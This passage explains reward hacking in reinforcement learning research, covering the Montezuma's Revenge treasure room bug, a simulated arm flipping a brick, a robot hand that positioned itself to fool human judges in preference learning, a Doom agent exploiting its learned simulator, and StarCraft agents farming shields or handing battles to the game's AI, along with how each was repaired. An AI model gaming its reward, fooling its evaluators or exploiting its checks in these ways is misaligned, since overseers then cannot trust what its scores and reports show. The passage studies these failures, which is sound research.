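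The full *Go-Explore* paper (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges this limit, stating that all its claims assume deterministic training is allowed. It also describes a weakness much like the one in Irpan's archery range example. Suppose an agent has to cross a busy highway and there is a bridge some way off. In a simulator that never varies, exploration will eventually find a lucky path between the cars that is shorter than the detour over the bridge. Exploration then passes that path to the next training phase, but no policy can follow it once the traffic changes.

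The same paper describes a little-known bug in Montezuma's Revenge called the treasure room curse. A certain sequence of actions lets the player stay indefinitely in the room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. Of the 100 exploration runs with the plain version, 57 solved the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring recording used the bug. To keep the bug from inflating the scores, the team trained the networks on the best recordings that did not use it. This repair was unusual because it changed the examples from which the networks learned and left the game and its scoring as they were. Since the second phase still rewards points, a network could in principle have found the bug again. The version with hand-written features spent less time on the bug because it was more likely to explore from the highest level reached so far.

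In *First return, then explore*, a 2020 preprint of an article that *Nature* published in 2021, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues partly answered Irpan's main objection by adding a version that never resets the emulator. It trains a network to return to a chosen situation by playing, with randomness present throughout. It averaged 97,728 points, more than eight times the previous record of 11,618, though it still relied on the hand-written features. The version with resets and the same kind of features averaged about 18 times as many points as the version without them. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much the resets helped, but it suggests that Irpan was right to take them seriously.

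By then the team had adopted the testing rule that its own earlier results had not met. When Ecoffet and colleagues worked out the previous record for each game, they excluded every result that other researchers had tested only with idle starts, as Uber had done in November 2018. They also discounted Agent57, a rival system that had passed human scores across the Atari games at about the same time, because its evaluation was mostly deterministic and did not meet the community's standard.

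### Episodes that never end

Researchers also used different time limits, and the introduction of sticky actions did not settle which to use. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, pointed out that most recent papers stopped an episode after 30 minutes of play, while Machado and colleagues had stopped it after five. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies and its score grows steadily with time, so the same agent scores about six times as much under the longer limit. A limit also hides differences between good agents, because they all reach it with nearly the same score. The human world records took hours of play, longer than either limit. The 2020 Go-Explore agents reached a limit of 400,000 frames, or nearly two hours of play. When Ecoffet and colleagues removed it, one agent often passed 40 million points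 in Montezuma's Revenge, after the equivalent of 58 hours of play.

Toromanoff and colleagues wanted to remove the time limit altogether, but when they did, some episodes never ended. An emulator bug, which the old time limits had hidden, left the game in a state where it neither ended nor gave any reward, even after more than 20 hours of random actions. This happened consistently in BattleZone and less often in Yar's Revenge. The agent gained nothing from the bug, so this was not an exploit, but one such episode was enough to spoil a training run.

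They changed the rule for ending an episode instead of fixing the bug. An episode now ends after five minutes without any reward, or after 100 hours at the latest. They had found the two faulty games by chance and warned that others might behave the same way, which is a good argument for a general rule over two separate patches.

The rule applies only to an agent that earns nothing. An agent that baits enemies in Q*bert keeps earning points, and without a 30-minute limit it can continue for as long as the cycle holds. As with the invented boat, longer episodes let a loop earn more points. When Toromanoff and colleagues calculated mean scores, they capped endless games at 200% of the human record.

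Researchers sometimes repaired the software itself. A bug in the Arcade Learning Environment kept scores from going above 1 million, and Ecoffet and colleagues patched it in 2020 to compare their agent fairly with the human record of 1.2 million on Montezuma's Revenge. In the other cases here, where faults raised scores or stopped a game from ending, researchers changed the test conditions or the training examples, or only reported the fault.

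Each change of rules makes the older scores harder to use. Toromanoff and colleagues measured this for Rainbow on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record. The scores in Rainbow's original publication implied a median of 4.20% across the games. When they retrained Rainbow under the rules of Machado and colleagues, which include sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no signal when the agent loses a life, the median was 2.61%. This drop of 1.59 points is almost as large as the 1.8-point gap between Rainbow and the much older DQN when both follow the same rules. Some of the drop may come from differences between the two implementations, or from chance, since they had the resources for only one training run on most games.

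The obvious remedy is to rerun the old agents under the new rules, but by their estimate one agent takes about a week per game on a single graphics processor, and more than a year for the whole suite. Machado and colleagues had given the same reason to explain why researchers so often compare their new results with old ones from a different test.

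## Simulated robot hands: repairing the reward and the human judge's view

Atari researchers used the scores that games companies had written, mostly without changing them. Picking up a brick has no ready-made score, so people who train simulated robot arms have to write the reward themselves or ask somebody to watch the arm and judge it. In 2017, one team wrote a reward and another relied on human judges, and both teams' agents earned reward for grasps they had not made.

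### A brick turned upside down

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues set out to train a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The simplest reward is 1 at every step while the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. Agents trained on it from the normal starting positions learned nothing, because random movements hardly ever lead to a grasp, let alone a stack.

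The team therefore added shaping rewards. In the final version the agent receives a single amount at each step, which depends on how far it has got:

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers approaching the first brick | 0 to 0.125, rising as they get closer |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as it nears its place on the second brick |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

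The paper justifies the 3 cm rule by saying that such a height "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That is reasonable for the brick as a whole, but at some stage the team measured the height at the wrong point on the brick. The agent turned the brick over, which raised the measured point and earned the grasping reward without any grasping.

Krakovna and colleagues, whose list of exploits made the case well known, describe the reward, slightly inaccurately, as the height of the brick's bottom face. A reader of the forum copy of DeepMind's essay asked why the agent had not put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised the bottom face further. A co-author replied that the agent got a fixed bonus once the face was above 3 cm, so raising it further added no reward.

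The flip was probably not the best policy under the faulty reward. With the published values, a flipped brick could earn at most 0.5 per step, or 75 in an episode, while agents that stacked reliably had returns above 100. If the values were the same when the flip appeared, the agent had learned an easy trick with a lower return than the real task. Better exploration might have helped it learn to stack instead, but correcting the measurement was much simpler.

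Popov and colleagues present the flip as one of several "unexpected failure cases" they met while designing the reward, and they show it in a video. They did not study it in a separate experiment, and they don't give a training curve for the faulty version or say which point on the brick replaced the wrong one. It is fairly safe to infer from their wording and the final results that they repaired the measurement.

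In another of these failures, the agent picked up the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. This can happen because the scheme rewards holding the brick at every step, which a potential-based bonus would not do.

The paper does measure how much the final reward helped. Agents whose only bonus was for grasping learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a bonus for reaching the brick sped this up, but the agents still did not learn to stack. Only the full scheme in the table solved the task from the normal starting positions. It needed under 10 million steps, which would take 16 robots less than ten hours. The trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starts.

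The team also found a way to train without the shaping rewards. They started each episode at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so some attempts began with the stack nearly finished. A reward of 1 for success alone was then enough, and every agent learned the task within 1 million steps. This method removes the grasping bonus that the flip exploited, but it requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already stack bricks.

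Even the final reward has no term for which way up the first brick is. It counts the bricks as stacked when the centre of the first lies inside a small box above the second. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the first brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the brick below. Without such a rule, an agent might earn the full reward by holding the brick upside down in the right place, if the box is large enough.

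Martin Riedmiller, one of the paper's authors, described a similar repair on a real machine in a 2023 interview with the podcast TalkRL. His team had trained a controller in simulation to shape the hot plasma in a Swiss fusion reactor with magnetic coils. The controller worked on the reactor, but it used some coils in a way that put mechanical strain on the equipment. The designers of the reward hadn't known that this was a bad idea, though the plasma physicists did. The team added a constraint against using the coils that way, and the controller found a different policy. Riedmiller said that only testing reveals such behaviour.

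### Learning a reward from human choices

Writing down every condition for a good grasp is tedious, but people can usually recognise one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to replace the handwritten reward. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says they can't tell. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict a reward for each moment of behaviour. The agent then trains on the predicted rewards.

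To learn from a choice, the reward model has to turn its predictions into a probability. If it predicts total rewards of R₁ and R₂ for the two clips, the probability that the person prefers the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Equal totals give a 50% chance that the person chooses the first clip. Totals of 2 and 1 give 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. If the person then chooses the first clip, training widens the gap between the totals a little. If the person chooses the second, training pushes the totals the other way, nearly three times as hard, because the model had given that choice a low probability. Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, so that a single slip would not distort the model too much.

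The agent and the reward model train while the judge compares clips, so the judge sees the agent's new behaviour as it changes. The researchers trained three copies of the reward model and showed the judge the pairs of clips on which the copies disagreed most, though they found that in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

With 700 human choices per task, the method nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. It could also teach behaviour for which no reward existed. A one-legged robot learned to backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

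The researchers took some precautions against shortcuts. They blacked out the score in Atari games because the reward model could have learned to read it. They also removed the penalty for large joint forces from the robot tasks, since a person watching a clip cannot see those forces. The researchers told the contractors who judged the clips to consider only events they saw. This is a sensible way to keep judgements consistent, but it means the agent earns reward for whatever looks right on the screen.

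### The hand in front of the camera

A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the human judge as if the hand were holding the object. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to the single camera angle, which made depth hard to judge.

The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The reward model, the learning algorithm and the judges' task could all stay the same. The judges' better-informed choices would then teach the reward model that placing a hand in front of an object is not the same as grasping it.

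Only OpenAI's blog post describes the trick and the repair. Neither the full paper nor the shorter conference version by Christiano and colleagues mentions the grasping task, although Krakovna and colleagues credit the paper for it. The white lines may well have worked, but the only public evidence is one sentence in the post, from the people who added them, which says that they "addressed this particular problem". The post gives no success rate from before or after the repair, although the simulator could easily have counted how often the hand really lifted something. The post's one animation of the hand shows the trick and the white lines together, so it is not evidence of better behaviour after the repair.

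### What happens when the feedback stops

Christiano and colleagues did test a different safeguard, which was to gather choices throughout training rather than only at the beginning. A program made the choices by looking up the true reward, so human error played no part. Gathering choices only at the beginning led to poor performance. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, resulting in extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events indefinitely.

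The likely reason is that an untrained Pong agent often misses the ball and rarely scores, so early clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but very little about what happens when the ball gets past the opponent. Leike, Martic and Legg explain in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that once feedback stops, the agent keeps reaching situations that nobody has judged, and the reward model has to estimate their value. The agent then learns to seek out the situations that the model overestimates.

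Continuing feedback tends to correct such a mistake. The agent finds and repeats behaviour that the reward model overrates, so clips of that behaviour reach the judge. The judge prefers other clips, the model lowers its prediction, and the agent tries something else. This is the usual cycle of repair and retraining, except that it runs continuously and the judge never has to work out what is wrong with the reward.

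Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern in a follow-up on nine games, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Persistent reward hacking appeared only when they froze the feedback. Two experiments with closely related methods and overlapping teams are limited evidence, but the explanation is simple and the effect in Pong is clear.

Continuing feedback also has limits. Leike and colleagues estimate that a person reviews around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour, so a rare exploit can go unseen for a long time. In the Atari experiments, the rate of new choices fell as training went on, and the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000, so old corrections eventually dropped out. Short clips also hide some faults. Two seconds of a Pong volley look like competent play, and a judge can mark the clip down only when the other clip shows something better,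 such as a point won.

More feedback would not have exposed the hand in front of the camera either. The judges believed they were seeing a grasp, so each further choice would have reinforced the reward model's mistake. Continued feedback corrects a model that has misunderstood its judges, but when the judges themselves are wrong, someone outside the feedback loop has to notice, as the OpenAI team did.

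### What a stronger agent could still exploit

Once the brick's height is measured at a suitable point, no agent, however capable, can earn the grasping bonus by turning the brick over on the table. This repair covers only the fault that the team had found. The handwritten reward does not detect new tricks, and an agent with finer control of its fingers has more ways to meet the stacking rule without stacking the bricks as intended. Dharna and colleagues advise researchers to keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

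The white lines are a broader repair, since they should help against any trick that depends on misjudged depth, including ones nobody has thought of. A person may also spot odd new behaviour that no formula mentions. But the lines don't show how firmly the fingers hold the object. A more skilful hand could touch it in the right place without gripping it, or hold it so loosely that it would fall just after the clip ends, and an honest judge would approve. A second camera or a longer clip would help with some of this. But as long as the reward depends on what a judge can see, an agent can earn it by making the clip look better, and more capable agents will be better at doing so.

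The difficulty remains when an AI model replaces the human judge. *RoboReward*, a 2026 study of AI models that score videos of robots, describes errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel and not clearly placed on it, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. People would easily have caught both mistakes.

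## An agent that cheated inside a learned copy of Doom

Christiano and colleagues replaced a handwritten reward with a neural network that learned from people's choices. A year later, in *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) replaced the game itself with neural networks trained to imitate a level of the shooting game Doom. They trained an agent entirely inside this imitation, which researchers call a world model or learned simulator, and then tested it in the real game.

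In the level, Take Cover, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player, who can move left, move right or stay put. The agent earns 1 point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The task counts as solved when an agent survives an average of more than 750 steps over 100 episodes. The weakness was in the environment rather than the reward, which is hard to fault because survival is the whole aim of the level.

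### How the learned game works

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 episodes of a player moving at random in the real game. They used the recordings to train a compressor, a network that reduces each frame of 64 by 64 pixels to 64 numbers and can roughly redraw the frame from them.

They then trained a predictor that takes the current frame's 64 numbers, the agent's action and the predictor's memory of earlier steps, and outputs probabilities for the next 64 numbers. It also estimates the probability that the player is about to die, and the episode ends if this exceeds 50%. A random draw from the predicted probabilities gives the next frame, which goes back into the predictor with the agent's next action. Repeating this produces a playable game without running any of Doom's code, though the copy is rough and gets even the number of monsters wrong.

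The last part, the controller, chooses the actions. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It has 1,088 weights, while the predictor has about 1.7 million and the compressor about 4.4 million. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller with an evolution strategy, from the same family of methods that found the Q*bert exploits. In each round, they tested 64 controllers for 16 episodes apiece in the learned game.

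The agent never trained in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber state in the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), that they used the real game only to collect the random recordings and to run the final test.

### Fireballs that vanish

In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all during some episodes. When a fireball started to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real Doom.

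In the learned game, a fireball exists only in the predictor's output. If an odd sequence of movements makes the predictor give a low probability to a fireball in the next frame, the fireball will probably disappear. The recordings of random play contained few such sequences, so training had done little to correct the predictor's guesses about them. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a policy that exploits these sequences usually fails in the real game because it "visits states where the model is wrong".

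The controller's inputs made the trick easier to find. A human player sees only the screen, but the controller received the 64 numbers for the frame and the predictor's entire memory, another 1,024 numbers. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to showing a player the internal state of the game engine. About 94% of the controller's weights applied to the memory, which the predictor uses to determine whether a fireball will appear. The controller could change the memory only through its actions, but because it could read the memory, it could learn which actions led to a future without fireballs.

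Ha and Schmidhuber changed the learned game and let the controller keep using the memory. Hiding the memory might have helped, but the memory also contains useful information about what is coming. In a separate car-racing task, the controller averaged 906 points with the memory and 632 without it.

### The temperature setting

The repair makes the predictor's output more random. For each number in the next frame, the predictor assigns probabilities to several possible ranges of values. A setting called the temperature, written τ, controls how closely the random draw follows these probabilities. At τ = 1, the draw follows them exactly. Higher values make unlikely outcomes more common, and lower values make them rarer.

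In the usual form of this method, the draw raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose, as a simplification, that the predictor gives a 10% chance that a monster fires and a 90% chance that it does not. The chance of a fireball in the learned game is then

P = 0.1^(1/τ) / (0.1^(1/τ) + 0.9^(1/τ)).

The monster's chance of firing is 10% at τ = 1, about 16% at τ = 1.3 and about 1% at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.1 it is about 3 in ten billion, so the monster practically never fires.

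The fireball trick relies on the predictor responding to certain movements in a certain way. A higher temperature makes that response less dependable, much as sticky actions did with memorised Atari sequences, so the controller does better by learning to dodge. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game over 100 episodes. The ± figures are standard deviations across episodes.

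| Temperature in training | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | not applicable | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier agent on a public leaderboard | not applicable | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. Almost any controller survives to the time limit, so training does not select for dodging, and the trained controller does no better than random play in the real game. At 0.50, according to the interactive version of *World Models*, the monsters fire only rarely.

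The top two rows are therefore poor evidence about the fireball trick, because the learned game was so easy at those settings that the controller had no need to cheat. The comparison between 1.00 and 1.15 is more informative. From 1.00 to 1.15, the score in the learned game fell by 227 points and the score in the real game rose by 224, as one would expect if the extra randomness had removed points that the agent was earning by tricks. According to the interactive version, the agent still occasionally puts out fireballs as they form at 1.00.

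Too much randomness also hurts. Fireballs in the learned game start to move erratically, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. Survival then depends less on skill, so the agent learns less from training. At a temperature of 1.30, the real score dropped to 753, which was barely a pass, although the controller played more safely and its scores varied much less between episodes.

### A repair with a measured effect

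Unlike the white lines and the corrected brick reward, Ha and Schmidhuber's repair came with a measurement of its effect. They adjusted a single number, the temperature, and published the result at each setting. The real game also gave them an independent test. Doom's own code, which the repair did not change, decides whether a monster fires there, so fooling the predictor earns nothing. The exploit, the repair and the scores all appear in the main text of the paper. Dharna and colleagues retell the fireball trick at length in their collection but do not mention the temperature repair.

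Ha and Schmidhuber also needed the real game to choose the temperature. Scores in the learned game fall steadily as the temperature rises, so someone with only that game would probably have chosen 0.10 instead of 1.15, the best setting in the real game. But because they chose 1.15 by its real score, 1,092 may somewhat overstate the agent's performance.

The table also seems to include only one trained controller per temperature. Over 100 episodes, the gap of 224 points between the controllers trained at 1.00 and 1.15 is about three times its standard error, so those two controllers very likely differ in skill. The gap is weaker evidence that training both again would produce a similar difference.

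Later attempts to reproduce the results were mixed. In his guide to reproducing the work, *world models experiments* (2018), Ha uses a temperature of 1.25 and promises a real score above 900. Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, report that they could not reproduce the temperature results. Their version without a temperature adjustment averaged 849 over 1,000 real episodes, close to the original 868 at a temperature of 1.00. The score at 1.00 therefore looks reliable, but the further gain at 1.15 is less certain.

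### Learned simulators since 2018

Agents also exploit physics errors in hand-written simulators, but there a programmer can look for the faulty rule and correct it. A learned simulator has no separate rule for fireballs to edit. Its errors are also unavoidable in practice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a result about such errors similar to the theorem of Skalse and colleagues on rewards. Unless a simulator ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does, or ranks them all equally, it will rank some policy above one that is actually better. The proof covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, and the result holds even among policies that are close to the best. It still applies at a higher temperature, though raising the temperature can make bad policies harder to find or less rewarding.

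The same paper calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and the designers accept mistaken rankings as long as the simulator and reality do not both see a difference of more than 1 point. If δ is the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for the next state, the safe horizon is

H = 1 + 1/√δ.

With an error of 1%, the horizon H is only 11 steps. Covering a full Take Cover episode of 2,100 steps would require an error below about 1 in 4.4 million. These figures are for a worst-case guarantee, and agents often do well over much longer horizons without one.

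Wellmer and Kwok switched off a random selection of connections inside the predictor at each step, so the controller had to cope with a game that kept changing slightly. The predictions became less accurate, but the real Doom score rose from 849 to 933. In a car-racing game where they also trained only inside the simulator, the score rose from 388 to 610. Unlike temperature, this method does not need a predictor that outputs probabilities. Like temperature, though, it can change the task too much, which is why the Doom score fell to 339 when they applied it to a predictor that had not trained with missing connections.

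Another approach is to retrain the simulator on what the agent does. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed this in 2018 for harder tasks. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that this is needed because a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) applies the idea to robots, adding each improved policy's behaviour to the data for a simulator that predicts video. It reports that two rounds raised real-world success rates by 36.7% and 26.6% on two tasks.

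Retraining requires access to the real environment, which may be slow or dangerous. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft using only recorded play. Their agent, Dreamer 4, starts each imagined episode from a recorded situation and is penalized for straying from a frozen copy of a policy that imitates the recordings. This should keep it closer to situations in the simulator's training data, but it also discourages unusual strategies that would work in the real game.

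Other methods try to detect when the simulator is unreliable. *WoVR* (2026) warns that robot policies can learn to exploit imagined successes that are physically impossible. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a second model to estimate how reliable each imagined episode is, and gives less reliable episodes less influence on learning. The paper acknowledges that its hand-designed warning signs may miss some kinds of error. RWM-U, a system for a four-legged robot, uses five predictors and subtracts their disagreement from the agent's reward.

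Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found that this disagreement was good at identifying the worse predictions but greatly understated their errors. Singh also made 18 slightly retrained copies of the robot simulator, all of which predicted the robot's motion better than the original at both one and eight steps ahead. Singh then trained policies inside the copies and tested them in a separate physics engine. Policies from 13 of the 18 copies failed, although the original simulator had produced policies that could walk.

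## StarCraft battles: farming shields and handing control to the game

Ha and Schmidhuber's agent cheated inside a rough copy of a game. In StarCraft II, agents trained in the commercial game itself. Researchers still had to write the reward and the code that connected the agents to the game, and the agents found a fault in each.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark of 14 small battles. SMAC keeps only the fighting from StarCraft and leaves out gathering resources and putting up buildings. Each unit on one side is a separate agent that sees a limited circle around itself and can move, stop or attack an enemy within range. The game's built-in AI, a set of handwritten rules, controls the other side. The agents win if they kill every enemy within the time limit, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

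At each step, the whole team receives points equal to the damage it just dealt. It also gets 10 points for each kill and 200 for winning the battle. Samvelyan and colleagues then scale the points so that the most a team can earn in a battle is around 20. Since the goal is to win, the points for damage and kills are a shaping reward. Researchers can switch them off and train on a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

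### Damaging the same shields again

Units of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields that attackers must remove before they can hurt the unit. The shields grow back if nobody hits the unit for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to exploit this by repeatedly letting a Protoss enemy's shields recover and then damaging them again, when they could have killed the enemy.

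In an invented example, an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points. Killing it outright earns 150 points for damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for the victory, or 360 in all. If the agents first strip the shields and let them recover, they earn 50 extra points. They can still win afterwards, whereas the boat in the invented race had to choose between looping and finishing. A larger victory bonus would therefore not stop them, provided that later rewards count in full and they leave enough time to win.

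Samvelyan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in their experiments, so a reward is worth less the later it arrives. The table treats each attack as instantaneous and counts only the time the shields need to recover.

| Plan | No discounting | Discount 0.99, shields recover in 10 steps | Discount 0.99, shields recover in 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at once | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Strip the shields once, wait, then win | 410 | 376 | 316 |
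| Do so five times, then win | 610 | 424 | 229 |
| Do so ten times and never win | 500 | 332 | 183 |

In general, another round of farming pays if

S > V(1 − γᵏ),

where S is the number of shield points the agents remove per round, V is the total for winning at once, γ is the discount factor and k is the number of steps the shields need to recover. For the single enemy, farming pays if recovery takes up to 14 steps. Against five such enemies, each round is worth 250 points and an immediate win 1,000, so farming pays up to 28 steps. Larger armies make it more tempting because the victory bonus stays at 200 while the shields add up. Agents can also attack one enemy while another recovers, which makes waiting cheaper than these sums suggest. Samvelyan's account doesn't give the discount factor or the battle in which the farming appeared, so nobody can check the sums against the real case.

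The danger of staying in the fight does little to deter the agents. The reward that Samvelyan and colleagues describe has no penalty for taking damage or losing units, so when a unit dies, the team loses only the points that unit could still have earned.

Farming can also be hard to recognise. In one SMAC battle between Protoss units, three long-range Stalkers face five close-range Zealots. The only way to win is to retreat, let the Zealots give chase and shoot them one after another, which takes at least 100 steps. A Zealot's shields may well recover during such a retreat even if the Stalkers are not farming, so a spectator would have to judge whether they could have killed the Zealot sooner.

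### What the shield repair could have been

Dharna and colleagues write that the exploit "was patched" but do not say how. They describe the exploited reward as counting both hit points and shield points, whereas the 2019 paper defines the damage reward as "hit-point damage". If that wording is exact, the team may have removed shield points from the reward. But "hit-point damage" could also be a loose name for damage of any kind.

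The other clue is the stated maximum of around 20 points. With the invented enemy, 360 points would scale to 20 and each extra round of farming would add about 2.8, so agents that farmed would exceed the maximum. The stated maximum is therefore consistent with a reward in which regrown shields no longer earn reward points, but it is almost as consistent with the team having set the scale from the enemies' total starting health without considering regrowth.

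Several changes to the reward would prevent shield farming. It could subtract points whenever shields recover, so that a round of farming earns 50 points and loses 50, as with the potential-based reward for the circling bicycle. It could also track each enemy's lowest combined health and shields so far, and give points only when the total falls below that level. Under either rule, the invented enemy yields exactly 150 points for damage by the time it dies, however long the fight lasts. Rewarding only the loss of hit points would lower this to 100 and give the agents no reward while they deplete the shields, which would make early learning a little harder.

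Training on the sparse reward would remove the incentive to farm shields, but agents would receive rewards much less often. It would not have prevented every exploit, because the other SMAC exploit, handing control to the game, appeared in experiments without a shaping reward.

### Letting the game fight the battle

In those experiments, Jakob Foerster recalled, the team thought training was going well until it watched the agents. Their units were leaving what Foerster calls the simulator's "field of control". Outside it, the connecting code no longer controlled them and StarCraft's built-in AI took over. This AI, which Foerster describes as "pretty competent", won battles, and the agents received the reward.

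Handing over control was attractive because it could raise the average reward and was easier to learn than fighting well. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a team that wins a fraction p of its battles averages 2p − 1. Suppose that an untrained team wins 2% of the time, for an average of −0.96. If it hands its units to the built-in AI in a battle between equal armies, that AI is fighting itself and presumably wins about half the time, for an average of 0. The units only have to learn to keep walking to get this result, whereas to do better by fighting they must learn to aim, retreat and concentrate their fire as a team.

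Foerster's claim that the behaviour maximised the reward is probably too strong for an even battle, because skilled agents can beat the built-in AI far more than half the time. QMIX, the best learning method Samvelyan and colleagues tested, reached a median win rate of 99% in a battle with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side. The handover was more likely an easy trick that the agents learned early, like turning over the Lego brick.

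The benchmark's main measure could not have exposed this exploit. Samvelyan and colleagues judge agents by the percentage of test battles they win. This would catch agents that farm shields until time runs out, but a battle that the built-in AI wins on the agents' behalf still counts as a win. In most of the earlier cases, a second measure, such as finished races or scores in the real Doom, could reveal that the reward was misleading. Here the reward already measured victory, and the problem was that the built-in AI was fighting in place of the agents.

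According to Dharna and colleagues, the team changed the environment's boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. They add that the team could instead have penalised the agents for each handover, and that they would then have classed the exploit as a flaw in the reward. The penalty would have had to be large enough to make a handover worse than fighting. In the rough numbers above, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the average for a handover from 0 to −0.5, which is still better than the −0.96 that an untrained team gets by fighting. The boundary change avoids this problem because it removes the option of a handover.

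The 2019 paper describes two related precautions. In the ordinary game, an idle unit that is attacked fights back without orders. Samvelyan and colleagues disabled this for the agents' side by using copies of the units with two settings changed, and left the enemy's units unchanged. They also let agents attack only enemies within a fixed range, partly because the game steers a unit toward a distant enemy when it is ordered to attack. Both measures keep the game from controlling units on the agents' behalf, and without them an agent could have earned some reward by standing still. But neither concerns units that leave the field, and the paper presents both as design choices. The team may have adopted them after seeing the handover or planned them from the start.

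### The 2019 paper and the accounts of 2026

Samvelyan and Foerster co-wrote the 2019 paper, so the later accounts are first-hand, though they appeared seven years after the benchmark.

| Matter | 2019 paper | Accounts published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shields grow back | Stated as a rule of the game | Given as the cause of the exploit |
| Agents farmed the shields | No mention | Samvelyan describes it |
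| Repair of shield farming | No mention | A patch, with no details |
| Agents left the field of control | No mention | Foerster describes it |
| Repair of the handover | No mention, though the paper describes limits on automatic fighting | A change to the boundary logic |
| Scores before and after either repair | None | None |

A reader in 2019 could have worked out that rewarding damage might cause problems when shields regrow, but had no way to learn that agents had exploited this. Samvelyan and colleagues did give advice that would have helped, noting that SMAC can save replays, which anyone can watch with a free program, and suggesting that the videos be used to comment on interesting behaviour. They did not mention that people watching battles had already found agents that were not fighting the battles.

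The 2026 accounts are also limited, because they are recollections without dates, training curves or videos and don't include the number of training runs that went wrong. The exploits are still easy to believe, because the details are specific and neither man had an obvious reason to invent them. There is less evidence that the repairs worked. Dharna and colleagues attribute the boundary change to the 2019 team, which suggests that the published win rates come from agents that did their own fighting, but nobody has published a comparison with and without the change.

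The order of events is also uncertain. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents broke the simulator after the team had patched the shield exploit, which would make SMAC a case of one repair leading to the next exploit. But Foerster places the handover in "the first experiments" without reward shaping, and shield farming needs a shaping reward for damage. He could mean the team's first experiments, or only the first ones without shaping. Either way, the two behaviours arose under different rewards, and neither man says that repairing one led to the other.

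### Agents that won without looking

By 2022 more than 600 publications had cited SMAC, and learning methods were winning nearly every battle in most of its scenarios. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, showed that many of these victories required little reaction to events. They trained agents that could see only the time step and their own identity number, and so could learn only a fixed routine. With one common learning method, these blind agents did as well as sighted ones in four of the scenarios, including a battle with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side. There were only four scenarios in which blind agents failed to learn a good policy with either of the two methods tested.

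This is the same weakness that the Brute exposed in Atari games. Each SMAC scenario began with the same units in the same places, and little that happened afterwards was random. In a second test, Ellis and colleagues trained a network to predict a skilled team's expected reward from the time step alone, without any information about the battle. Its typical error was between 5% and 10% of the average value for most of a battle.

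Ellis and colleagues changed the battles instead of disturbing the agent's controls, as the Atari researchers had. SMACv2 draws new armies and starting positions for every episode, and different types of unit see and shoot over different distances, as they do in the ordinary game. When Ellis and colleagues repeated the blind test, the blind agents failed to learn a good policy in any of the new scenarios, including those where sighted agents won often. The paper reports the fault, the repair and the result of the second test together, which makes this the best-documented repair in the benchmark's history.

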